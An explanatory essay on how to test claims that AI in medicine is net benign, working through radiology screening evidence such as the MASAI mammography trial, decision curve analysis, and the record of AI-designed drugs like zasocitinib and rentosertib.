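# Testing claims that an AI application domain is net benign

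## What it means to call an AI domain net benign

An AI application domain is a field in which people use artificial intelligence, such as radiology or drug design. Each domain contains many uses. A use is one kind of system doing one task in one setting, such as software that sorts mammograms in a national screening programme. To call a domain net benign is to say that AI does more good than harm there in total, compared with what would happen without it.

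People call AI in medicine net benign more often than AI in most other fields. The claim matters because regulators and hospital buyers have limited time and will scrutinize a field less if they believe it is safe. People debating a pause in developing the most capable AI also use the claim to identify what a pause should exempt.

In late 2025 a writer for City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, warned against heavy regulation of AI in health care, arguing that "the benefits of AI tools in medicine appear to outweigh the risks dramatically". Earlier in the article, the writer had granted that nobody can yet put precise figures on those benefits. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer and Nobel laureate, as saying of AI in medicine that "almost everything it's going to do there is going to be good".

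Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn that neglect of AI safety could end in human extinction. Clinicians who share that fear tend, like him, to treat medicine's specialised tools as a separate case. Westover and Westover, in *General AI May Revolutionize Neurology—Or It Might Be Bad*, a 2025 commentary for neurologists, define narrow AI as AI that excels at a specific task, such as interpreting medical images, but cannot transfer that expertise to other tasks. General AI can take on a wide range of problems. They grant that narrow AI has its own risks, such as algorithmic bias, meaning systematically worse results for some groups of patients, but write that "the stakes with general AI are considerably higher". This compares the risks of the two kinds of AI, but a hurried reader can easily mistake it for a claim that narrow AI is safe.

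People debating an AI pause are blunter about which AI is safe. In jacobjacob's *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (autumn 2023), Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, worried that the slogan "Pause AI" would delay "sponge safe" narrow systems that could save many lives. *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) argues for banning only the AI work that speeds up AI research itself, and states, "Basically all scientific discovery is completely safe". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, takes a similar view in Reuters' *Microsoft launches 'superintelligence' team targeting medical diagnosis to start* (2025). He wants to build specialist models, such as AI that develops molecules, that outperform people while posing "virtually no existential risk whatsoever".

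Suleyman and the pause debaters have extinction and loss of control in mind, while the City Journal writer is thinking of patients and hospital costs. A program could pose no existential risk and still miss a tenth of the tumours in every hospital that uses it.

### Four inferences behind the claim

People call an AI domain net benign because its purpose is good, its systems are narrow in scope, few harms are on record, or studies show an average benefit. They often give more than one of these reasons. Each has some merit, but none is enough without a further premise, which people usually leave out.

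Miles gives the clearest version of the argument from purpose. Ordinary technology, including narrow AI, gets people more of what they want, and since most people want good things, the results are mostly good. This argument supports a verdict on a domain only if the tool achieves its purpose in everyday use and its side effects stay small. In breast screening, a tool with a good purpose still disappointed. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes computer-aided diagnosis, an early kind of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. In trials, radiologists with the software did better than radiologists without it. Researchers later studied 430,000 mammograms from 200,000 women at 43 community clinics in three American states. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, clinicians performed 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer than before.

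The argument from purpose also requires that users with bad purposes be few or unable to do much harm. Radiology meets this condition fairly easily. Drug design meets it less easily because of dual use, which means that the same tool or finding can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Even *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause*, which recommends an AI confined to biology, acknowledges that people could misuse such an AI.

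In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) writes that a series of domain-specific systems "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges", meaning that such systems would be easier to keep working for human ends and under human control. Even if he is right, this would show that they are net benign only if every serious harm came from a system's breadth, and most medical harms do not. Chad McClennan, who runs a company that makes AI for ultrasound images, told City Journal that a task-specific system "doesn't improvise". That is an advantage over a chatbot, which may invent facts. But a system that never improvises can still be wrong, and it will be wrong in the same way for every similar patient in every hospital that installs it. According to Works in Progress, malpractice insurers think a broken algorithm is more likely than a human clinician to cause catastrophic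 payouts, because it can harm many people at once. Keep The Future Human, a website that favours building AI as a tool, compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger to argue that being a tool keeps a system from being inherently unsafe but does not guarantee that it is safe.

Sources disagree about which systems count as narrow. Westover and Westover list protein structure prediction, along with large language models, among the breakthroughs that are bringing in general AI, while Suleyman and *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* treat the best-known protein predictor, DeepMind's AlphaFold, as a prime example of a safe, specialized system. Suleyman's own list of application domains includes not only medicine and clean energy but also an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, which is a very broad job. A field of application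 can be narrow even if the system used in it is a general-purpose model, meaning an AI model that developers have trained on broad data and that can do many unrelated tasks. Anyone who argues from narrow scope therefore has to show that the system itself is narrow, which the name of the field doesn't establish.

A short list of reported incidents is evidence of few harms only if people are likely to notice harms, trace them to the AI and report them. Miles described how society normally handles a new technology: companies release it, people find that it is biased and complain, and the companies fix it. He thought this usually works out better than demanding proof of safety in advance. Elmore, who organises protests for a pause, asked what happens if the early mistakes of a powerful AI are too big to learn from. For medical AI, the more ordinary worry is that nobody notices the mistakes, since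 a missed tumour looks, on the day, exactly like a healthy scan. The number of reports that reach a regulator is roughly the number of uses, times the rate of harm per use, times the chance that a harm is noticed, traced to the AI and reported. To use invented figures, if ten million scans cause one harm per 10,000 scans, and one in a hundred harms is reported, then 1,000 injured patients produce ten reports. Premarket review, a regulator's check of a device before sale (in the United States usually through the 510(k) route), can't replace a count of what happens afterwards. Topol points out that nobody has objective data on whether patients do better or worse when they consult AI directly.

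An average benefit in studies is better evidence than any of this, but it can still mislead. A tool might find ten more cancers among 900 patients from the majority population but miss four more among 100 patients from a group that is rare in its training data. It would be beneficial on average, yet those 100 patients would be right to refuse it. The figures are invented, but Works in Progress reports that training sets tend to hold fewer cases from children, women and ethnic minorities, and that models generally do worse for them. Topol expects AI to widen health inequities unless people make a deliberate effort at fairness. An average can also hide a rare disaster. Westover and Westover remark that a 10% chance of fatal complications would rule out all but the most beneficial treatments, however well the other patients did. They apply this to general AI, but it holds for any field where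 the worst outcome is much worse than the typical one. Inferring "net benign" from an average therefore requires knowing how the gains and losses fall on different people, and the study must be large enough, or long enough, to have caught the rare outcomes.

### How the systems work

An image-reading system runs the brightness of each point in a scan through a long chain of arithmetic to produce a score between 0 and 1. To train it, developers start with a large set of scans that experts have already labelled, say "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". After each batch of examples, the training software adjusts the numbers inside the chain so that the scores move closer to the labels. After very many rounds, the program gives high scores to scans that resemble the labelled cases of disease. City Journal uses the example of a program that learns to identify tree species from labelled pictures, without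 being told about bark or leaves. CheXNet, a pneumonia model from 2017, was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and scores a new one in under a second. Somebody then has to choose an operating threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. The program never acquires a doctor's idea of what a disease is, and this shows in its mistakes. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a model that labels surgical staples as haemorrhages because staples leave bright streaks on the image.

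A molecule-generating system starts from a large collection of known molecules in a notation that a computer can handle, and learns which arrangements of atoms tend to occur together. It can then produce new arrangements that follow the same regularities, much as a language model produces new sentences. Most of them would be useless as medicines. Other models therefore estimate, for each one, how likely it is to have the properties the drug developer wants, such as a good fit with a protein that plays a part in some disease, and the developer keeps the best-ranked. The result is a list of candidates. Chemists still have to make them, and laboratory work, animal studies and trials in people still have to show that any of them is safe and does something useful. (AlphaFold has a different job, which is to predict the shape a protein folds into.)

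A wrong score from an AI that reads medical images can change a patient's care the same day, whereas a bad drug candidate would have to pass years of testing before reaching patients. That testing protects patients well, but it doesn't stop someone from making a harmful compound and skipping trials altogether.

### Counting mistakes

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that an image reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Suppose 1,000 people attend a screening clinic, 10 of them have the disease, and the system's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

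| | AI flags the scan | AI clears the scan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people with the disease | 9 true positives | 1 false negative |
| 990 people without it | 99 false positives | 891 true negatives |

The system flags 108 people and 9 of them are ill, so a flagged person has about a one in twelve chance of having the disease. The same software would do much better in an emergency department where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. There, the same two percentages give 180 true positives and 80 false positives, so more than two in three flags are correct. Accuracy alone is misleading here, because a program that cleared everyone in the screening clinic without checking them would be correct 99% of the time, compared with 90% for the system in the table.

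Moving the operating threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If a lower threshold caught the tenth case but reduced specificity to 80%, the clinic would have 198 false positives, and 99 more healthy people would get a worrying letter for one more diagnosis. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the disease and on what the follow-up test does to people.

Screening programmes track these trade-offs with two measures. The recall rate is the share of screened people whom the clinic calls back for further tests. In the table, it would be 10.8% if the clinic called back everyone with a flag. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, months or years after the scan. Some interval cancers were present at the scan and missed, while others grew afterwards.

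The table describes a program working alone on one set of patients. Both percentages can fall when the software moves to another hospital because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it processes in use. In most hospitals a person also decides how to act on the score, and people behave differently when they work with machines. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion, or the absence of one, over one's own reading of the evidence. Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability after working with automation, and a hospital may not notice it until the software goes down.

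### Rewriting the slogan as a claim that can fail

The claim "Radiology AI is safe" is too vague to be proved wrong. When one product does badly, a defender can call it a poor product, and when a study finds harm, the defender can say that hospitals will learn to use the technology properly. The first step in testing such a claim is to rewrite it so that some possible finding would disprove it. Suleyman's essay rightly asks how anyone would know that a technology does "much more good than harm", but he asks this about superintelligence as a whole, where nobody could answer it. A testable claim specifies the use, the alternative, the people who gain and lose, the period, and the harms that count.

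Naming the use precisely takes some discipline, because one domain contains many uses. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counted 1,039 radiology tools on the FDA's list at the end of 2025, and Works in Progress explains that most such models look for a single finding in a single type of image. A good trial of one tool therefore tells a buyer little about another. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a doctor reading them, has a narrowly defined use. It is for adults not already diagnosed with such damage, and it needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare or poor focus spoils them, it stops and refers the patient to an eye specialist.

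The alternative to a tool matters just as much. Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Works in Progress cites a comparison of the old mammography software with a second radiologist, which drew on ten trials and seventeen studies of double reading. Adding the software to one radiologist's reading did not raise the cancer detection rate and led to about ten percent more callbacks, while adding a second radiologist found more cancers and slightly reduced callbacks. A hospital with one overworked reader and a hospital with two could reasonably disagree about whether the same product is worth using. For misuse, the equivalent is marginal risk, the risk a tool adds beyond what is already possible without it.

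The alternative is also a whole service, and reading scans faster can change how much people use it. After American hospitals replaced film with digital images, waiting times for results fell by about half, and imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. Some of the additional scans saved lives, while others must have turned up harmless abnormalities that doctors felt obliged to investigate. Comparing one scan read with AI to one read without it would leave out all of these additional scans.

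A claim of net benefit should specify whose gains and losses it counts, because the patients who gain are often not the ones who lose, and staff and taxpayers are also affected. It should specify the period because benefits tend to arrive before harms. A study that ends when the radiologist signs the report will count the additional cancers detected but none of the interval cancers. The claim should also specify whether the harms counted include false alarms, delays, lost skills and misuse, and how many false alarms are worth one early diagnosis. That last number is a judgement that no trial can supply, and it should be included in the published claim.

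An AI domain is net benign if its total benefits exceed its total harms. Much of the rhetoric implies a stronger claim, that the domain has a lopsided risk profile, in which benefits exceed harms by enough that the total stays positive even under the least favourable plausible assumptions. Suppose a use saves between 8 and 12 lives per 10,000 patients and causes between 1 and 3 deaths. Its profile is lopsided because its lowest plausible benefit is well above its highest plausible harm. If it could cause anywhere from 1 to 9 deaths, it would probably still be net benign, but its profile would not be lopsided, and a regulator would have good reason to keep watching it.

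### "Radiology AI is safe", taken apart

Software does at least four jobs in a radiology department: it detects findings, helps diagnose them, sorts the queue, and drafts reports. The "net benign" slogan covers all four, but when it is restated for each job, the resulting claims have little in common.

Detection means noticing that something is there. A claim about detection might be that, in a national breast screening programme, one radiologist with a given AI product finds at least as many cancers over two screening rounds as two radiologists without it. There would also be no more interval cancers and no higher recall rate, and all of this would hold for women with dense breast tissue as well as for others. Such a claim is useful because any of several results would disprove it.

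Diagnosis means deciding what the finding is, which is hardest when two diseases look alike. Works in Progress mentions a 2022 study of a pneumonia model that did worse when the disease was mild, or when fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung resembled it. The alternative to such a program is a radiologist who can also read the patient's notes. The harms have to include treatment for a disease the patient does not have, which a detection study may not record. A restated claim would therefore have to list the look-alike conditions and state that radiologists who see the program's answer also make the right diagnosis more often in patients with those conditions.

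Triage software reorders the list of scans waiting for a radiologist so that urgent ones come first. City Journal builds its article around an invented patient whose torn aorta is spotted because an AI system moves his image to the top of the queue. Nobody in the story waits longer as a result, but in a real queue other patients would. If each scan takes ten minutes to read, moving the fifteenth scan to the front saves that patient 140 minutes and delays fourteen others by ten minutes each, so the total wait is unchanged. All of the benefit comes from giving the early slot to someone who needs it more, and a false positive causes the same delay without that benefit. So a claim about triage should state that patients with, say, a stroke will be treated sooner, and should set a limit on the additional wait for urgent patients whom the software failed to flag.

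Report drafting is the exception. The work is plainly radiology, but the systems generate language and many rest on general-purpose models, so their scope can't be called narrow. Reason's *AI Might Help Doctors Be More Efficient and Lower Medical Costs* cites a Northwestern University study in which generative AI sped up radiology documentation by 15.5 percent. Whether patients benefit depends on what the hospital does with the time saved, and Topol fears that administrators will use such savings to push more patients through. The characteristic harm is a fluent sentence about something that is not in the image. Eyal Klang, who directs research on generative AI at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, told City Journal about a test in which chatbots given an imaginary medical term elaborated on it about half the time. Those were general chatbots from 2024, and current models may do far better,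 but testing a claim about report drafting still requires counting invented and omitted findings in the signed reports and comparing them with those in reports that radiologists dictated themselves.

Judging radiology AI as a whole then requires adding its uses together and deciding how much weight each gets. Works in Progress found that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of radiology models, but only a minority of the scans that American radiologists handle. Counting good products would therefore give most of the weight to conditions that most patients who get scans do not have. It is better to weight each use by the number of people it reaches, but few of the people who call radiology AI safe mention that number.

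## Has the benefit been measured in patients?

Breast screening has some of the best evidence of any use of radiology AI. It reaches millions of healthy women, and a Swedish team has tested AI for it in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, rates only the evidence for colonoscopy as comparable, but the colonoscopy trials bear mostly on whether doctors lose skills, which is a later question. Drug design has no comparable evidence, because no trial randomly assigns patients to medicines designed with or without AI.

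### From test sets to patients

Evidence that an AI image reader helps patients comes in levels, and each level includes something the previous one leaves out.

The lowest step is accuracy on a test set of old images with known outcomes. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect reader 1. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms from Norway's national programme, on which a commercial model reached 0.93. The Norwegian researchers also calculated that if radiologists had read only the scans the model rated as high-risk, human reading would have fallen by about 70% and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers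 that screening had found. They did this analysis after the screening was over, so it did not affect radiologists' work or women's care.

Another weakness of test sets is that radiologists supplied many of the answers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares an older and a newer version of one mammography product on Norwegian data. The newer version was better at recognising cancers that radiologists had already caught at screening, giving its highest risk score to 93.5% of them, up from 87.1%. It was no better at recognising interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, and gave its highest score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

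The next level of evidence is a reader study, in which radiologists read the same images with and without the software. This tests how the software affects the person who will act on its score. But the readers know that no patient depends on their decisions, and the images usually include a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic would see. Studies in working clinics are a level higher, and measure how many cancers are found, how many women are called back and how long reading takes. The highest level measures patient outcomes: interval cancers, cancers that reach an advanced stage before diagnosis, and deaths. Good results at one level don't guarantee good results at the next. For example, software that found only slow-growing tumours would increase the number of cancers detected without preventing any deaths.

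### The precedent of computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection, the older kind of mammography software, had good results in trials with radiologists, then spread through American clinics before anyone had checked it at scale. The FDA approved it in 1998, and its use grew rapidly after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for it in 2002.

The first large check was the 2007 study of 43 community clinics described earlier, *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, by Fenton and colleagues. Besides the increase in biopsies, they found that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at the clinics that adopted the software, which means 300 more false alarms among 10,000 healthy women. The change in sensitivity was too small to distinguish from chance.

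*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared roughly 500,000 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with the software and 130,000 that they had read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. The study was published 17 years after the software reached the American market. The earlier results could be attributed to early products that worked from scanned film, in clinics that were still learning to use them, but most of that explanation does not apply here.

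### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial measured interval cancers, which makes it much stronger evidence than a reader study. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that they randomised 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, that left 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the comparison group, where two radiologists read each scan as usual.

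In the AI group, a commercial product called Transpara gave every scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University, where the trial's lead researcher works, the software also marked suspicious findings on the image for the radiologists. Because a radiologist read every scan, the trial compared two ways of running a screening service, not software alone with radiologists.

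The results came out in three parts. The first was a safety check on the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = .052), so the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection had not declined. The clinics called back 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading, while halving the number of readers for every scan would have cut it by 50%. A later analysis put the increase in cancers found at 29%. The results on interval cancers came last because the team had to wait up to two years after the scan for those cancers to appear.

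| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (roughly, over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |

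The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = .031), and Gommers and colleagues found it across age groups and breast densities. The difference came from invasive cancers. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that sensitivity for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without.

These results nearly meet the restated claim about detection in the previous section. But that claim covered two screening rounds, and the reported MASAI results cover only one. The claim also specified no increase in the recall rate, which was slightly higher with AI in the interim analysis, as one would expect when a clinic finds more cancers.

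### What "non-inferior" means

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the existing one by more than a margin the researchers fix in advance. The team would call AI-supported reading non-inferior if the 95% confidence interval ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of double reading.

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly passed because the upper bound was below its limit of 1.20. The data are consistent with a true effect anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. In absolute terms, the best estimate is that AI prevents 21 interval cancers per 100,000 women screened, but it might prevent 70 or add 28.

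That is good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers, but weak evidence of a reduction, which the publicity often described. ecancer published a statement that AI-supported mammography "reduces cancer diagnoses in the years following" a screening appointment by 12%. The published rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time.

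The margin is a value judgement. Twenty percent of 1.76 per 1,000 is about 0.35, so the margin allowed up to 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. A country that can't recruit enough radiologists might accept that risk in return for 44% less reading, but a country with plenty of them has less reason to.

### What MASAI leaves open

The largest open question is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. Per 10,000 women, AI-supported reading found about 14 more cancers, but only about two fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. The other dozen may be cancers that a later screening round would have found, so the women benefited from an earlier diagnosis. But some may be overdiagnosed cancers that were treated unnecessarily.

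The improvement in sensitivity doesn't settle whether patients benefited, because finding a harmless tumour raises sensitivity as much as finding a lethal one. Sensitivity in a screening trial is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI it was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%, purely because radiologists found more cancers.

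*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that the additional cancers suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis" because most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. This is plausible, and the lower counts of large and aggressive interval cancers also support it, although the trial reported those counts only descriptively. But an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would look the same at diagnosis. The next screening round should be more informative. If AI only brought diagnoses forward, that round should find fewer cancers in the AI group, whereas overdiagnosis would leave the two groups with similar numbers. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto that her team plans to study that round and the longer-term incidence of advanced cancers.

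MASAI has no result on deaths and is probably too small to produce one. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quotes University of Cambridge figures that Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year and thereby prevents about 1,300 deaths. At that rate, one round of screening for 53,000 women prevents about 33 deaths. If AI made screening a tenth more effective, the two groups would differ by about three deaths, too few to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. Interval cancers are a sensible substitute because mammography has been shown to save lives, but they don't measure deaths directly.

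The trial also tested only one product, Transpara version 1.7, in one country. The maker has since released a version that scored cancers differently in the Norwegian comparison. A hospital that relies on MASAI when buying the current version or a competitor's product is assuming that the trial's results carry over to that product.

### Other screening trials

When MASAI's final results appeared in January 2026, Allegretto described it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with results. Several non-randomised studies had similar findings on detection. The European panel cites two, in which the number of cancers found rose by 17% and 18%. In the first, false positives also fell by 32% and reading workload by 34%. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* examines the use of AI in Germany's screening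 programme, which normally uses two independent readers. Studies like these show what happens in ordinary clinics, but without randomisation, the women or radiologists in the AI group may differ from those in the comparison group in ways that affect the result.

Other researchers have used AI as an additional reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the software's score. If the score passed a set level, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This triple reading did better than conventional reading, but it loses much of the labour saving, so it meets a different need from MASAI's.

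*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial in women whose mammograms looked normal but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. The trial randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to have an MRI scan or not. The main outcome was advanced breast cancer over 27 months, defined as interval cancers, invasive tumours over 15 millimetres and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. Shroff's *AI-Guided MRI Cut Delayed Breast Cancer Detection After Normal Mammograms* reported a favourable result for this general approach in December 2026. A trial designed like ScreenTrustMRI can show that MRI helps the women the AI selects, but because every woman in it had a high score, it can't show by itself that AI selects better than an older criterion such as breast density.

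A much larger trial, EDITH, has just begun. Led by the universities of Cambridge and Warwick, it opened in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will extend to 30 screening sites. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million. At least one radiologist will still read every scan, and Zhang reports that the health service will change its procedures only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current system. With more than six times as many women as MASAI, EDITH could considerably narrow the uncertainty about interval cancers. It will also test AI in a country where operating thresholds have already failed to work as intended on local machines, which a later section discusses.

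### Weighing cancers found against false alarms

In MASAI, AI-supported reading found more cancers at no visible cost in false positives. Most tools force a trade between the two, and Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, proposed a formula for weighing it:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of people tested, TP the number of true positives and FP the number of false positives. The threshold p is the lowest probability of disease at which one would be willing to act, for instance by calling a woman back for more tests.

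The weight p/(1 − p) follows from the meaning of p. Suppose acting on a real cancer does good B and acting on a false alarm does harm H. Someone undecided about whether to act at probability p must think the expected good, p × B, equals the expected harm, (1 − p) × H. So H/B = p/(1 − p), and each false alarm cancels that fraction of a true positive. A woman who would want more tests once her chance of cancer reached 2% values finding one cancer as much as avoiding 49 false alarms. If she would wait until the chance was 20%, she values it as much as avoiding four.

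A hypothetical tool finds 10 more cancers per 10,000 women and causes 50 more false alarms. At p = 2%, the false alarms subtract 50 × 0.0204, or about 1, from the 10, so the net gain is equivalent to finding about 9 more cancers with no extra false alarms. At p = 20%, they subtract 50 × 0.25 = 12.5, which leaves a net loss of 2.5. The net gain becomes a net loss above p = 1/6, or about 17%. Two people who accept all of the study's numbers could therefore disagree about whether to buy the software because they choose different values of p.

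| Change per 10,000 women | More cancers found | More false alarms | Net benefit at p = 2% | Net benefit at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool | 10 | 50 | +9.0 | −2.5 |
| MASAI | 14 | 0 | +14 | +14 |
| Computer-aided detection, 2007 study | 0 | 300 | −6.1 | −75 |

The MASAI row is positive for any value of p, and the result is robust. If the trial had by chance missed 20 additional false alarms per 10,000 women, the net benefit at p = 20% would still be +9. The older software has a negative net benefit even for a woman who is very willing to have more tests.

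The formula counts every cancer found as a benefit, so it ignores overdiagnosis. Suppose that treating one harmless cancer does as much damage as catching one dangerous cancer early does good. If seven of MASAI's fourteen additional cancers were harmless, treating them would cancel out the benefit of finding the other seven. Nobody yet knows how many were harmless, and that number matters far more to the verdict on MASAI than the false alarms do.

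### Drugs that AI helped to design

MASAI randomised women to AI or no AI, so it measured the effect of using AI. A drug trial randomises patients to the drug or to something else, so it measures the effect of the drug, however the drug was designed. When AI helped design the drug, a successful trial shows that AI can contribute to a good medicine, but not whether chemists would have found an equally good one without it.

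As of October 2026, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, Takeda's daily pill for psoriasis, which blocks the enzyme TYK2. Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026) reports two large trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients. After 16 weeks, 71.4% and 69.2% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 10.7% and 12.6% on placebo and 32.1% and 29.7% on apremilast, an existing pill. Serious adverse events were also more common on zasocitinib, affecting 3.0% of patients, compared with 1.5% on apremilast and under 1% on placebo, although the investigators saw no new kind of safety problem.

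Zasocitinib has also outperformed its closest rival, Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, which blocks the same enzyme. In a direct comparison, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, against 14% on Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027.

This is a real benefit, measured in patients against what they would otherwise take. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to AI. IntuitionLabs traces the drug to work that began around 2016 at two American companies, Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger, which used physics-based modelling to calculate how tightly candidate molecules would bind to a target that other researchers had already validated. Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI can "massively increase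 the throughput" of compounds that researchers design and screen. He is describing a faster search for a molecule to fit a known target. There is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do before a drug counts as AI-discovered.

Rentosertib has a stronger claim to the label but much weaker evidence. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills many patients, using AI to identify the target, a protein called TNIK, and then to generate the molecule. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a 12-week trial in China that divided 71 patients equally among three dosing schedules and a placebo, on top of their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, and the drug was tolerable, with occasional liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium. It drew attention for its results on forced vital capacity,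 the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this rose by 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 millilitres with placebo.

With about 18 patients in each group, a few unusual patients could account for much of that difference, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether anyone lives longer. A large confirmatory (phase 3) trial is under way, and the first patient received a dose in September 2026.

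Other candidates have failed. IntuitionLabs lists DSP-1181, the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, which its developer abandoned in 2022, and BEN-2293, which missed its efficacy targets in 2023. Schrödinger stopped work on SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths. Human trials expose some patients to risk in order to protect later ones, and an account of AI drug design has to include those deaths. It also has to compare their rate with the rate for conventionally designed drugs tested in equally ill patients.

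### Faster discovery and better medicines

Judging whether AI improves a drug's odds requires success rates for each trial phase, because individual successes and failures are weak evidence. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, written for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Meier, Markey and van Langen made a first attempt to measure these rates by examining the pipelines of biotech companies built around AI. ProMarket gives figures from a BCG analysis of about two dozen molecules, shown here beside the FDA's general figures.

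| | What it tests | Drugs in general that move on | AI-discovered drugs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | about 70% | 80–90% |
| Phase 2 | Signs of an effect, in up to several hundred patients | about 33% | about 40% |
| Phase 3 | Benefit and safety, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 25–30% | no record yet |

The size of the advantage depends on the baseline. BCG compared its phase 1 figure with a historical rate of about half, which gives AI a much larger advantage than the FDA's 70% would. For phase 2, it took 40% as the usual industry rate. On BCG's baselines, 34 of every 100 AI-discovered drugs entering trials would get through both phases (0.85 × 0.40), compared with 20 of every 100 others (0.50 × 0.40). But the phase 1 rate is based on two dozen molecules, so two or three different outcomes would move it by ten points. IQVIA (2026), which supplies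 data to the drug industry, reports a more recent phase 1 rate of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at emerging companies. That is below BCG's range, but still higher than the rate for similar companies' other programmes. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that the early advantage might not hold up in later testing.

The pattern makes sense if AI is mainly improving the chemistry. A molecule with good drug-like properties is more likely to be safe and to reach the right tissue, which helps in phase 1. Phase 2 depends much more on whether blocking the target improves the disease, and a well-made molecule aimed at the wrong target will fail there. If AI were choosing better targets, phase 2 results should improve, and so far they haven't.

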